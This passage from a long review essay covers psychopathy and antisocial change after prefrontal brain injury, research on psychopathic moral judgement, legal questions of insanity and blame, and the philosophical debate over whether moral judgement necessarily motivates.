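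A weaker aversion to harming someone directly could explain these answers. But a person who approves of sacrificing one person to save several may still care about everyone involved, and many philosophers would give the same answer. Patients with vmPFC damage also judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people do, so they may have trouble taking intentions into account.

These patients are not consistently cold or calculating, either. They are more likely than other people to refuse an unfair share of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Anger may explain this better than indifference does. But they also give less to strangers when they can divide the money as they like.

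### Injuries in early childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. One, a woman, was run over at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied and attacked people, and later neglected her baby's needs. The other, a man, had a tumour removed at three months. He grew up to lie, steal, threaten people and run up debts, and took no responsibility for his child. Neither showed guilt, though both came from stable homes and had siblings who behaved normally.

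Their intelligence was normal, but unlike EVR they did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. They thought of few ways to handle a social conflict and approached moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, which is more typical of ten-year-olds. The researchers suggested that the patients had never acquired the knowledge that people injured as adults keep. That would fit Blair's view that children need emotional responses to learn morality. But both patients also had trouble with a puzzle that required planning, so a broader problem with learning could have contributed.

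*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex in the first years of life* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) examined all seven suitable patients in an Iowa registry. Their injuries dated from before birth to the age of five. Six had severe social problems, five of them despite broadly normal intelligence and one with low intelligence. The seventh, a nine-year-old girl, behaved fairly normally. None of seven people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes had severe social problems, although three had mild ones.

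Patients in the series were selected by their injuries, which makes it more informative than a collection of striking cases. But two of them match the pair from 1999 in age and injury, so they may be the same people. Both fitted the profile, and without them the count is three of five. The psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour also knew the purpose of the study.

The most consistent problems were impulsivity and unstable emotions, while only three of the seven patients had a marked lack of anxiety. Early prefrontal damage can therefore cause lasting antisocial behaviour, but these patients' strong, changeable emotions differ from the shallow emotions of classic psychopathy.

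### J.S. and the psychopathic inmates

Some people become violent after brain damage in adulthood. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes J.S., an electrical engineer in his fifties who had been quiet and never aggressive. After a head injury in 1996, he hit nurses and threw furniture. He once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He expressed no regret and blamed the staff for being too slow. Scans showed damage to the underside of both frontal lobes and probably to the left amygdala.

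Blair and Cipolotti gave J.S. and five psychopathic inmates of a London prison the same tests.

| Test | J.S. | Psychopathic inmates (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why story characters behave as they do (of 24) | 24 | 22.6 |
| Say that a character would feel afraid (of 9) | 1 | 8.4 |
| Say that a character would feel angry (of 10) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Say that a character would feel embarrassed (of 20) | 0 | 11.2 |
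| Identify socially inappropriate acts (of 11) | 1 | 9.8 |
| Cards played in a game with growing losses (of 100) | 15 | 91.2 |

J.S. could follow what people thought but, unlike the psychopathic inmates, he could not work out that they would be afraid, angry or embarrassed. The inmates also kept playing the losing card game much longer than he did. J.S. did well on the Iowa gambling task too, so a loss of somatic markers does not easily explain his behaviour.

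Blair and Cipolotti proposed that J.S. could no longer restrain himself by anticipating other people's anger. Most people who think of adjusting a stranger's baby's nappy, for example, stop because they expect the mother to object. Blair and Cipolotti distinguished this impairment from the weak response to others' distress that Blair's theory attributes to psychopathic people. Both J.S. and the five inmates he was compared with could hurt people without remorse, but only J.S. had severe trouble working out what others would feel. The sample was small, though some of the differences were very large.

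### Amygdala damage without psychopathy

S.M., an American woman, has a rare genetic disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She has trouble recognising fear in faces, though in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she recognised it normally when they told her to look at the eyes. Snakes and haunted houses do not frighten her. But in a later experiment she panicked when she breathed air high in carbon dioxide, so she can feel fear.

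Researchers who have worked with S.M. describe her as friendly, and she does not have the callous, exploitative personality of a psychopath. Her case shows that neither a badly damaged amygdala nor poor recognition of fear is enough to cause psychopathy. Her case is consistent with Blair's theory if the disease did most of its damage after she had learned, as a young child, to dislike hurting people. The theory would be harder to reconcile with someone who had no working amygdala from birth and still developed ordinary concern for others.

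### Looking for a shared injury

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues collected 17 cases of people who began committing crimes after a brain injury. No single region was damaged in all of them, but the researchers found that the injured areas were all connected to the same network, which included parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. However, they used the lesion network method that van den Heuvel and colleagues later criticised, so the finding is weaker evidence than it first appears.

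In 2025 Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues looked for damaged connections in 17 cases of criminal behaviour and compared them with 706 patients who had other symptoms after brain injuries. The most consistent finding was damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, the fibre bundle between the frontal and temporal lobes that Craig and Motzkin examined in psychopathic people. The comparison makes the result more convincing, because damage that is common after any brain injury would not have stood out. But the criminal cases probably overlap heavily with Darby's, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

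### The problem with choosing cases by crime

Both teams started with offenders and looked back at their injuries. This method can show which injuries offenders have in common, but not how often those injuries lead to crime. Suppose 2,000 people damage the right uncinate fasciculus and 20 of them later commit crimes. If doctors publish only those 20 cases, every case in the literature will have the injury, even though 99 per cent of people with it never offended. The 706 comparison patients do not solve this, because researchers chose them for their symptoms too.

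Doctors may also look for a brain injury because someone has committed a crime. Charles Whitman killed more than a dozen people in Texas in 1966, and pathologists then found a brain tumour. Nobody would have written about the tumour as a possible cause of violence if he had not killed anyone. Even when a crime follows an injury, the timing may be a coincidence, or the person may have offended because of drinking, unemployment or a broken marriage that came after the injury.

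In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) searched the literature for lasting antisocial changes after brain injury and found 85 cases, which they called surprisingly few given how far back the records go. Of the 37 people with damage to only one side of the brain, 26 had it on the right, which fits Kletenik's result. But they also cite patients who did not become antisocial despite extensive damage to both frontal lobes.

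A better approach is to start with the injury and measure what follows. Researchers at Iowa asked people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), and others who knew them well, about a wide range of psychopathic traits. They compared the answers with those for healthy people and for patients with damage elsewhere. The only significant difference was that the vmPFC group was more fearless than the healthy group. Group averages can hide a few patients who changed dramatically, and a moderate difference could go undetected in a small group. But the result suggests that vmPFC damage does not usually produce a psychopathic personality.

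### Acquired and developmental psychopathy compared

The table describes typical patterns, though individuals vary widely. "Developmental" psychopathy means the ordinary kind, which begins in childhood without a known brain injury.

| Trait | Prefrontal damage in adulthood | Prefrontal damage in early childhood | Developmental psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Often poor in daily life, even if the person can describe a good plan | Poor in daily life and sometimes on tests | Often impulsive, but some people plan frauds or violence carefully |
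| Guilt | Often reduced, but some patients still report guilt or regret | Little or none in the two best-known cases | Little or none, especially with high Factor 1 scores |
| Aggression | Mostly irritable outbursts | Mostly impulsive, including theft and assault | Both impulsive and planned |
| Insight | Often poor, including about how they have changed | Poor, with denial and transparent lies | Often deny responsibility, but may know how to make a good impression |

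The clearest difference from psychopathy is the lack of planned aggression. J.S. usually attacked people when they interrupted his routine, and never to get something he wanted. The two adults injured as infants stole and lied, but their attempts to hide it were almost childlike. None of them resembled a swindler who spends months winning someone's trust.

People with acquired sociopathy are therefore usually more like the impulsive Dean than the remorseless Martin. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues accordingly defined sociopathy in their survey as behaviour that broadly overlaps with Factor 2 but not necessarily with Factor 1.

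Philosophers have cited patients like EVR as possible examples of people who make moral judgements without being moved by them. EVR knew what he ought to do but often failed to do it. However, he also struggled to choose a restaurant or get ready for work, so his case is better evidence of a general failure to turn knowledge into action than of a specific loss of moral motivation.

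## Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Cima's claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care depends on what "know" means. Suppose Martin, the charming and remorseless prisoner, is thinking of cheating a widow out of her savings. He may know that people call this wrong, much as a tourist knows that the locals disapprove of wearing shoes indoors. He may also understand that it is wrong because it would leave her poor and frightened, even if fraud were legal. Finally, he may treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it, and weigh that reason against the money.

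Few researchers doubt that psychopathic people know which acts others call wrong, since Cleckley's patients could recite moral rules fluently. The main dispute is whether psychopathic people understand why those acts are wrong. It is harder to learn from interviews whether they treat wrongness as a reason not to act, because someone can say he would never steal and then do it.

### Hitting and talking in class

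In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about two kinds of misbehaviour. Moral transgressions, such as hitting, harm someone or violate their rights, while conventional transgressions, such as talking in class without raising a hand, only break a local rule. The table shows how children usually answered.

| Question | Hitting another child | Talking without raising a hand |
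|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| How serious is it? | Very | Less serious |
| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | No | Yes |
| Would it be wrong at a school with no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone | It breaks a rule or disrupts the lesson |

Most children answer this way by age four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Blair expected psychopathic people to answer differently. If they had never learned from victims' distress, they would think that hitting, like talking in class, is wrong only because someone has forbidden it.

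In 1995 Blair gave the task to 10 psychopathic and 10 non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. Only the non-psychopathic offenders distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. The psychopathic offenders judged hitting much as the others did but treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too, which was the opposite of the mistake Blair had predicted. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers.

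Blair suggested that the psychopathic offenders wanted to look good. A man who hopes for release may want to show that he now respects the rules, and if he can't tell which rules depend on authority, he may condemn every breach. This is plausible, but a man who could tell the difference might also condemn every breach to impress the examiner. Blair's result therefore cannot show whether the men lacked moral understanding. The study also needed repeating because it had 10 men in each group.

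### The forced-choice version

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders could not score well by condemning every act. They told 109 offenders that half of the listed acts were moral transgressions and half were conventional, and asked them to sort the acts. Anyone who called every act a moral transgression would get half of them wrong.

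Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed. A sample of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27, so a large deficit is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Some facets of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new version was easier. Knowing that half of the acts belong in each category helps people sort them, and an intelligent person can work out how others use the word "moral" without sharing their understanding. He notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in answers, and that offenders with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. In his view, these men had to rely on their own judgement when intelligence was not enough, and their emotional deficits then showed.

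This reading fits Blair's theory, but it rests on one of several facets tested, and testing several makes a chance result more likely. Both versions of the task also leave some doubt, because Blair's version let offenders condemn everything and the forced-choice version may have let clever offenders guess the pattern.

### Whether the task measures moral understanding

The task also has problems unrelated to psychopathy. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, as they would about hitting. Nichols concluded that the task picks out rules backed by strong feelings, including disgust, and not only rules against harm. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that 71 per cent of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests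 badly, so they may have seen it as harmful.

Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions when the examples seemed equally serious. Researchers have also found that people in some cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs than Turiel did.

A later experiment by Royzman's team suggests a different explanation for Blair's result. They asked whether wearing pyjamas to work would be acceptable in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say no. Blair's psychopathic offenders made a similar mistake, so they may have found it hard, or not worth the effort, to imagine different rules.

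### Moral dilemmas

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch to divert it towards one person, or pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call pushing the man a personal harm, because it involves direct physical contact, and pulling the switch an impersonal one. Most people are more willing to pull the switch than to push the man. If the reluctance to push comes from an emotional response to hurting someone, psychopathic people should be more willing than others to push, as patients with vmPFC damage are.

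In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to commit impersonal harms than personal ones, and answers did not differ significantly between groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people understand right and wrong normally.

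This evidence is too weak for such a broad conclusion. Comparing groups of 14 and 23 men gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is close to a full standard deviation. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were more willing to act than both other groups, though the differences were not statistically significant. Reasonable people also disagree about these dilemmas, so giving the usual answers doesn't show that someone knows cheating a widow is wrong.

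The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?", which is about what a person would choose, not what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is consistent with their knowing the same standards as everyone else but giving them less weight. However, the participants were students and all their choices were hypothetical.

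In *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had missed a difference by mixing types of psychopath. They divided 24 psychopathic prisoners into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups and compared them with 24 other prisoners. The table shows how often each group said they would perform the act described.

| Group | Personal harms | Impersonal harms and rule-breaking |
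|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, low anxiety (12 men) | 58% | 73% |
| Psychopathic, high anxiety (12 men) | 49% | 79% |
| Not psychopathic (24 men) | 46% | 59% |

Both psychopathic groups accepted more impersonal acts than the other prisoners did, but only the low-anxiety group accepted significantly more personal harms. This seems to support the idea that primary psychopaths have a weaker aversion to hurting people. However, Koenigs and colleagues found no significant difference between the two psychopathic groups in their planned comparison. They found one only after dividing these men into thirds by anxiety and comparing the top and bottom thirds, which had eight men each.

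The impersonal acts included lying on a tax return to save money. A man who agrees to that is probably thinking of himself, so willingness to act in these scenarios does not always come from wanting to help the most people.

### Concern for consequences, norms and inaction

Someone might push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track because he cares a great deal about the five, because he cares little about killing, or because he simply prefers doing something to doing nothing. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe the CNI model, which separates these explanations. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction.

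The model uses different versions of the same dilemma. In one example, a foreign student volunteering at a hospital has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill the student. In the other two, she will die unless the hospital director sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

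In the model, a person decides by consequences with probability C. If not, he follows the norm with probability N. If he does neither, he chooses inaction with probability I. When consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, as in the trolley dilemmas, the chance that he acts is:

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Priya and Ben are two imaginary people with no general preference for action or inaction (I = 0.5). Priya has C = 0.4 and N = 0.5, while Ben has C = 0.1 and N = 0. Priya's chance of giving the lethal drug to stop the deadly virus is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Ben's is the same, at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.55.

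| Choice | Consequences favour it? | Norm favours it? | Priya | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the lethal drug to stop a deadly virus | Yes | No | 55% | 55% |
| Give the lethal drug to prevent stomach cramps | No | No | 15% | 45% |
| Send her home, risking stomach cramps | Yes | Yes | 85% | 55% |
| Send her home, risking deaths | No | Yes | 45% | 45% |

Ben would kill the student almost half the time to spare people cramps. A researcher who used only ordinary trolley dilemmas would miss this and think he and Priya had the same moral outlook.

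Gawronski and Ng think psychopathic people's willingness to sacrifice one person more likely reflects weak concern about causing harm than strong concern for the majority. Findings from research using the CNI model are broadly consistent with this view. In 2022 Dillon Luke, Craig Neumann and Gawronski found that people with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, but found no reliable relation between those traits and sensitivity to consequences. A low score for sensitivity to norms doesn't show whether someone fails to understand a norm or understands it and gives it little weight.

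### Accidents and threats

If psychopathic people judge acts without responding to the victim's suffering, their judgements should differ most from other people's when the suffering is the main reason an act seems bad. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* with 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners. In one story, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison and the friend dies. In another version, the label reads "toxic" but the powder is sugar, so Grace believes she is poisoning her friend but does no harm.

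The prisoners rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable).

| Type of act | Psychopathic | Not psychopathic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that happens | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Accidental harm | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| No harm intended or done | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The psychopathic prisoners could clearly tell murder from making coffee, and they condemned failed attempts as strongly as the others did. They were more lenient only about accidents. Young and colleagues think this is because the victim's death affected them less. But leniency towards Grace is also a defensible moral view, since she had no way of knowing that the sugar was poison. The difference in leniency was only borderline significant, and across all 64 men in the study, PCL-R scores correlated only weakly with leniency about accidents (*r* = 0.22, *p* = 0.08).

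In one scenario from Cardinale and Marsh's (2015) *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, a stranger laughs at you in a park and you throw a rock at him. In some versions it knocks him out. In others you miss on purpose, and he either sees the rock coming and runs away frightened or walks on without noticing. Participants with lower psychopathy scores thought frightening him was worse than missing without his noticing. Those with higher scores saw little difference, although they disapproved of injuring him and rated his fear as highly as the others did.

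This result matches the popular description of psychopathy unusually closely, because the high scorers recognised the fear but did not think it made the act worse. It is also fragile, because the two experiments had only 39 and 51 participants, mostly young women from a university and the surrounding area, and anyone above the group's median counted as a high scorer. When Cardinale and Marsh used the full range of psychopathy scores and allowed for high scorers' tendency to find every act more acceptable, the scores did not predict judgements about frightening someone.

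### Moral reasoning and moral foundations

Other researchers ask people to explain their moral judgements. In the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons for saying that Heinz should or shouldn't steal it. He thought people begin with self-interest, such as avoiding prison, then emphasise other people's expectations and the law, and that some go on to general principles such as the value of life. Some early studies found that psychopathic offenders reasoned at a lower level than usual, while others found a higher level or an ordinary one.

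In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) gave 191 students a test based on this theory. Those who described themselves as more selfish and manipulative on the LSRP gave less weight to general principles (*r* = -0.29). Verbal intelligence did not explain this. But most other psychopathic traits had little or no relation to moral reasoning, and psychopathic traits did not consistently predict answers to trolley dilemmas.

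*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of six studies using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how relevant people think different considerations are to right and wrong. People with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm (*r* = -0.26), fairness (-0.17), purity (-0.15) and authority (-0.14). The correlation with loyalty to one's group was not significant. These answers concern priorities, so someone who thinks suffering matters less may still know that others object to causing it.

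### The pooled result

In their main analysis, Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies of dilemmas and moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual moral judgement at 0.14 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, but the moral reasoning result was not significant on its own.

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. If the participants formed two equal groups, a random person from the more psychopathic group would give more unusual answers than one from the other group about 58 per cent of the time. The true correlation may be lower, because it was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

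The result is strong evidence against the idea that psychopathic people in general have grossly abnormal moral judgement. It is weaker evidence on whether their judgement is fully intact. Most samples came from the community or universities, and the analysis left out the moral/conventional task. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit, though it isn't necessarily one.

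Sackris argues in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that illness is unlikely in principle to disable moral judgement alone, because people use the same general capacity to judge moral and other questions, and no part of the brain is devoted to morality. But a selective problem would not require a special moral faculty. If people judge harm partly by responding to victims' distress, a weak response could distort those judgements and leave others untouched, much as colour-blindness affects judgements of whether fruit is ripe more than judgements of distance.

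### What legal tests of insanity ask

Courts do not usually treat psychopathy as insanity. The English test for insanity dates from the 1840s, after Daniel M'Naghten killed the prime minister's secretary. A defendant is legally insane if, because of a disease of the mind, he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. In England, a defendant who knew his act was illegal cannot use the defence that he did not know it was wrong. Most psychopathic offenders know that their acts are illegal, and many try to avoid being caught.

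Some American states use a broader test based on the Model Penal Code of 1962. It excuses a defendant who, because of mental disease or defect, lacks substantial capacity to "appreciate" the wrongfulness of his act or to obey the law. The code excludes any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Its drafters intended this clause to keep psychopaths from using the defence, which might otherwise seem to cover someone who knew the rules but could not see their point.

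Lawyers can still argue that psychopathy should reduce a sentence. In Brian Dugan's 2009 death-penalty case in Illinois, the defence called Kent Kiehl as an expert witness. According to Sackris, Kiehl told the jury that emotion probably did not inform Dugan's choices as it does other people's. The jury sentenced Dugan to death, but Illinois abolished the death penalty before he could be executed.

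### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, and perhaps none. He reasons that people deserve blame only for the wrong they can understand, and that if psychopaths see hurting someone as no worse than double-parking, they do not understand how serious their acts are. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett similarly argue that someone who cannot tell moral wrongs from conventional ones is not a moral agent and should therefore not be held criminally responsible.

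Heidi Maibom thinks people are morally and criminally responsible if they know the rules and know that breaking them leads to punishment. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols point out that people blame and punish those who break mere conventions. A driver who parks across two spaces deserves a fine even if he thinks parking rules are arbitrary. On this view, a psychopath who sees robbery as a breach of convention still deserves blame for it.

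The parking example is a better argument for punishing psychopaths than for blaming them severely. People condemn a robber more harshly than a bad parker because the robber disregarded someone's fear and loss. A robber who could not see why these mattered might deserve less condemnation for cruelty, but the law could still punish him for an act he knew was forbidden and could have avoided. Similarly, a court could reasonably fine Hare's colour-blind driver for ignoring a light he knew meant stop.

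The case for excusing psychopaths also depends on a deficit that researchers have not reliably found. Levy, Fine and Kennett relied on Blair's early experiments, but neither the forced-choice study nor the pooled results show that psychopathic people in general fail to understand moral wrongs. A particular defendant might still have a severe deficit, but a high PCL-R score would not establish it, so his lawyers would need other evidence about him. They would also need to show that he was unable to take his victim's suffering into account. Some experiments on empathy suggest that psychopathic people can do this when they have a reason to. If he could, his failure to do so during the crime would be a weaker excuse.

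## What psychopathy shows about moral judgement and motivation

Cima describes psychopaths as people who know right from wrong but don't care. This assumes that someone can judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it. Some philosophers think this is impossible. If they are right, a psychopath who doesn't care at all hasn't really judged the act wrong.

### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

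Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* uses an example to show why many people think moral judgement and motivation are connected. On election day, you persuade a friend that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, but says he is going home to bed and doesn't see why the fact that he ought to vote gives him any motive to do it. You would probably wonder whether he had really accepted your conclusion.

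Motivational internalism generalises this reaction. In its strong form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least to some degree. Because the claim is about necessity, a single possible exception would refute it. A friend who feels a slight pull towards the polling station but still goes to bed is not an exception, since the claim requires only some motivation.

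Externalists think that whether a moral judgement motivates someone depends on what else that person wants. Most people care about others or want to be good, so their moral judgements usually move them. Someone without such desires could make the same judgements without being moved by them. Philosophers call this person an amoralist.

Michael Smith, a leading internalist, argues that externalists cannot easily explain why motivation so reliably follows changes in moral judgement. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Externalists can explain this by saying that she wants to do whatever is right. Smith replies that a good person cares directly about things like fairness and her friends' welfare, and that caring only about "doing the right thing" is a kind of fetish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's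 *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that externalists answer that a good person can care about these things and also about doing what is right.

This dispute bears on what moral judgements are. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never motivate. If they are right and moral judgements always motivate, then moral judgements cannot simply be beliefs, and it becomes harder to say that they describe moral facts.

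Depression is a problem for strong internalism. A mother with severe postnatal depression may firmly believe that she ought to feed her baby regularly yet feel no motivation to do it. Smith therefore defends a conditional form, which he calls the practicality requirement. It holds that someone who judges that it is right for her to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He counts depression and weakness of will as forms of practical irrationality. Other internalists hold that moral judgement and motivation are connected at the level of whole societies rather than individuals.

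| Version | Claim about someone who judges that she ought to act | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | She is at least slightly motivated | A possible person who sincerely judges this and has no motivation at all |
| Conditional (Smith) | She is at least slightly motivated or practically irrational | A possible person who is practically rational, sincerely judges this and has no motivation |
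| Communal | She belongs to a society where moral judgements generally come with motivation | A possible society whose members make moral judgements but are generally unmoved by them |

Philosophers on both sides often appeal to what people would ordinarily say about such cases. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, told 176 people, nearly all students, about Anna, who watches a television programme about a famine and has no motivation at all to give money. They asked whether Anna could still think that she is morally required to give.

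| Description | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing more about Anna | 76% |
| Anna is mentally healthy and functions normally | 79% |
| Anna is deeply depressed | 79% |
| Anna is apathetic | 60% |
| Anna is a psychopath | 42% |
| Nobody in an imaginary society is ever motivated to give | 72% |

These answers are a problem for Smith, because most participants thought a healthy, normal Anna could be an amoralist. Most sided with the internalists only when Anna was described as a psychopath, which may reflect a popular belief that psychopaths don't understand morality. Only about a third of participants who had never studied philosophy thought the psychopathic Anna could make the judgement, compared with about half of those who had. A survey cannot settle whether amoralists are possible, but internalists can no longer assume that ordinary speakers agree with them.

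### Roskies's argument from brain injury

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, replaced the imaginary amoralist with real patients. She argued from people like EVR, whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood:

1. These patients sincerely judge that they morally ought to do certain things.
2. They have no motivation to do them.
3. If strong internalism were true, nobody could combine the two.
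4. Strong internalism is therefore false.

Roskies also argued against retreating to a weaker version of internalism. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's requirement amounts to the claim that people who want to do what they judge best are motivated to do it. She therefore concluded that internalism is either false or trivially true.

Smith has a partial answer, because he gives a fuller account of rationality. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine explains that, for Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly and has desires that fit together in a way she can justify. This account makes his requirement more than a definition. It also lets him answer the objection based on Roskies's patients, since someone who spends hours failing to choose a restaurant is a plausible example of practical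 irrationality. Her argument is therefore a much greater threat to the strong form than to Smith's.

### Whether the patients have moral beliefs

Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients might reason about morality without believing what they say. A person with no view about slavery can still see that if enslaving people is wrong, selling them is wrong too. EVR's good performance in a moral interview might show only this skill at reasoning.

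Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that skill with "if" statements would not be enough to explain how the patients answer moral questions. A person who accepted only the "if" statement could not say whether it is wrong to sell human beings. The patients answer such questions, usually in the same way as other people. Cholbi also accepted that they understand moral concepts and are not merely repeating other people's opinions, which makes it hard for him to deny that they believe what they say.

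Cholbi also argued that a person's behaviour is evidence of what she believes, and that the patients don't behave like people with moral beliefs. Roskies replied that Cholbi has assumed internalism if the argument requires everyone who believes an act is right to be motivated to do it. If it requires only that believers are usually motivated, the patients may be exceptions.

His remaining argument was that if the patients are bad at working out what other people believe, they may also be bad at reporting their own beliefs. Roskies pointed out that they pass ordinary false-belief tests and have trouble mainly with other people's feelings. A person can also know that he believes something without having grounds to attribute the belief to anyone else. Fermat presumably knew that he believed his last theorem, though he had no good reason to think that anyone else did.

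Roskies proposed that people need a working vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. She compared this to hippocampal damage, which stops people from forming new memories of facts and events but leaves many old ones. Such a patient still believes what he remembers about his childhood. Similarly, EVR could keep the moral beliefs he had formed before his operation, even if damage had cut their connection to emotion and motivation. Her proposal would also explain why the two adults injured as infants reasoned about morality so poorly. If moral motivation depends on how the brain is wired, someone could hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it.

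Her reply makes it hard to maintain that the patients have no moral beliefs. But there may be no simple answer to whether they do. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* suggests treating moral beliefs as sets of dispositions and "believe" as a vague word. EVR was disposed to say that certain acts were wrong and to defend that view, but he was often not disposed to act on it. He might then be a borderline believer, much as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness, which would make him a poor counterexample.

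### Whether the patients judge what they themselves should do now

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, made a different objection. Internalism concerns judgements a person makes about her own situation, such as "I ought to do this now", but EVR's tests asked mainly about hypothetical situations. He could say what someone should consider if a bank teller paid out too much, yet he might never think "I ought to give this back" when he was holding the extra money himself.

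Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, likewise lists difficulty turning abstract moral claims into practical, first-person knowledge as one feature of this condition. The fault would then occur in moving from a general rule to a personal judgement, and internalists make no claim about motivation before someone has made that judgement.

Roskies could reply that the step from a general moral belief to a particular one is very short. A man who believes that people ought to return money paid by mistake, and who notices that he has been overpaid, should have little trouble concluding that he ought to return it. EVR is intelligent, so it would be surprising if he failed to draw such a conclusion. But the explanations Linquist and Bartol favour include a failure to notice that a situation calls for a decision, which his test scores cannot rule out. In a better experiment,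 researchers would give patients real opportunities to act well and ask them at that moment what they thought they should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies accepted in 2007 that researchers had not yet done the best tests and that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Whether the patients lack motivation

Roskies's main evidence for missing motivation was that the patients' skin did not respond normally to emotionally charged pictures. This falls far short of showing that their moral judgements did not motivate them. Looking at a photograph of a disaster is different from judging that one ought to do something, and the patients' responses returned when they described the pictures aloud. People can also be motivated without sweating, as when someone calmly returns a library book because she thinks she ought to.

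Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the patients form weaker judgements about what they ought to do than other people, and so have weaker motives to do it. Their desire for larger or more immediate rewards then wins out, so their bad decisions don't prove that motivation is missing either. Even strong internalists can accept this, because they claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation. Having some moral motivation might also help explain why people injured as adults are rarely violent, though habit could explain that too.

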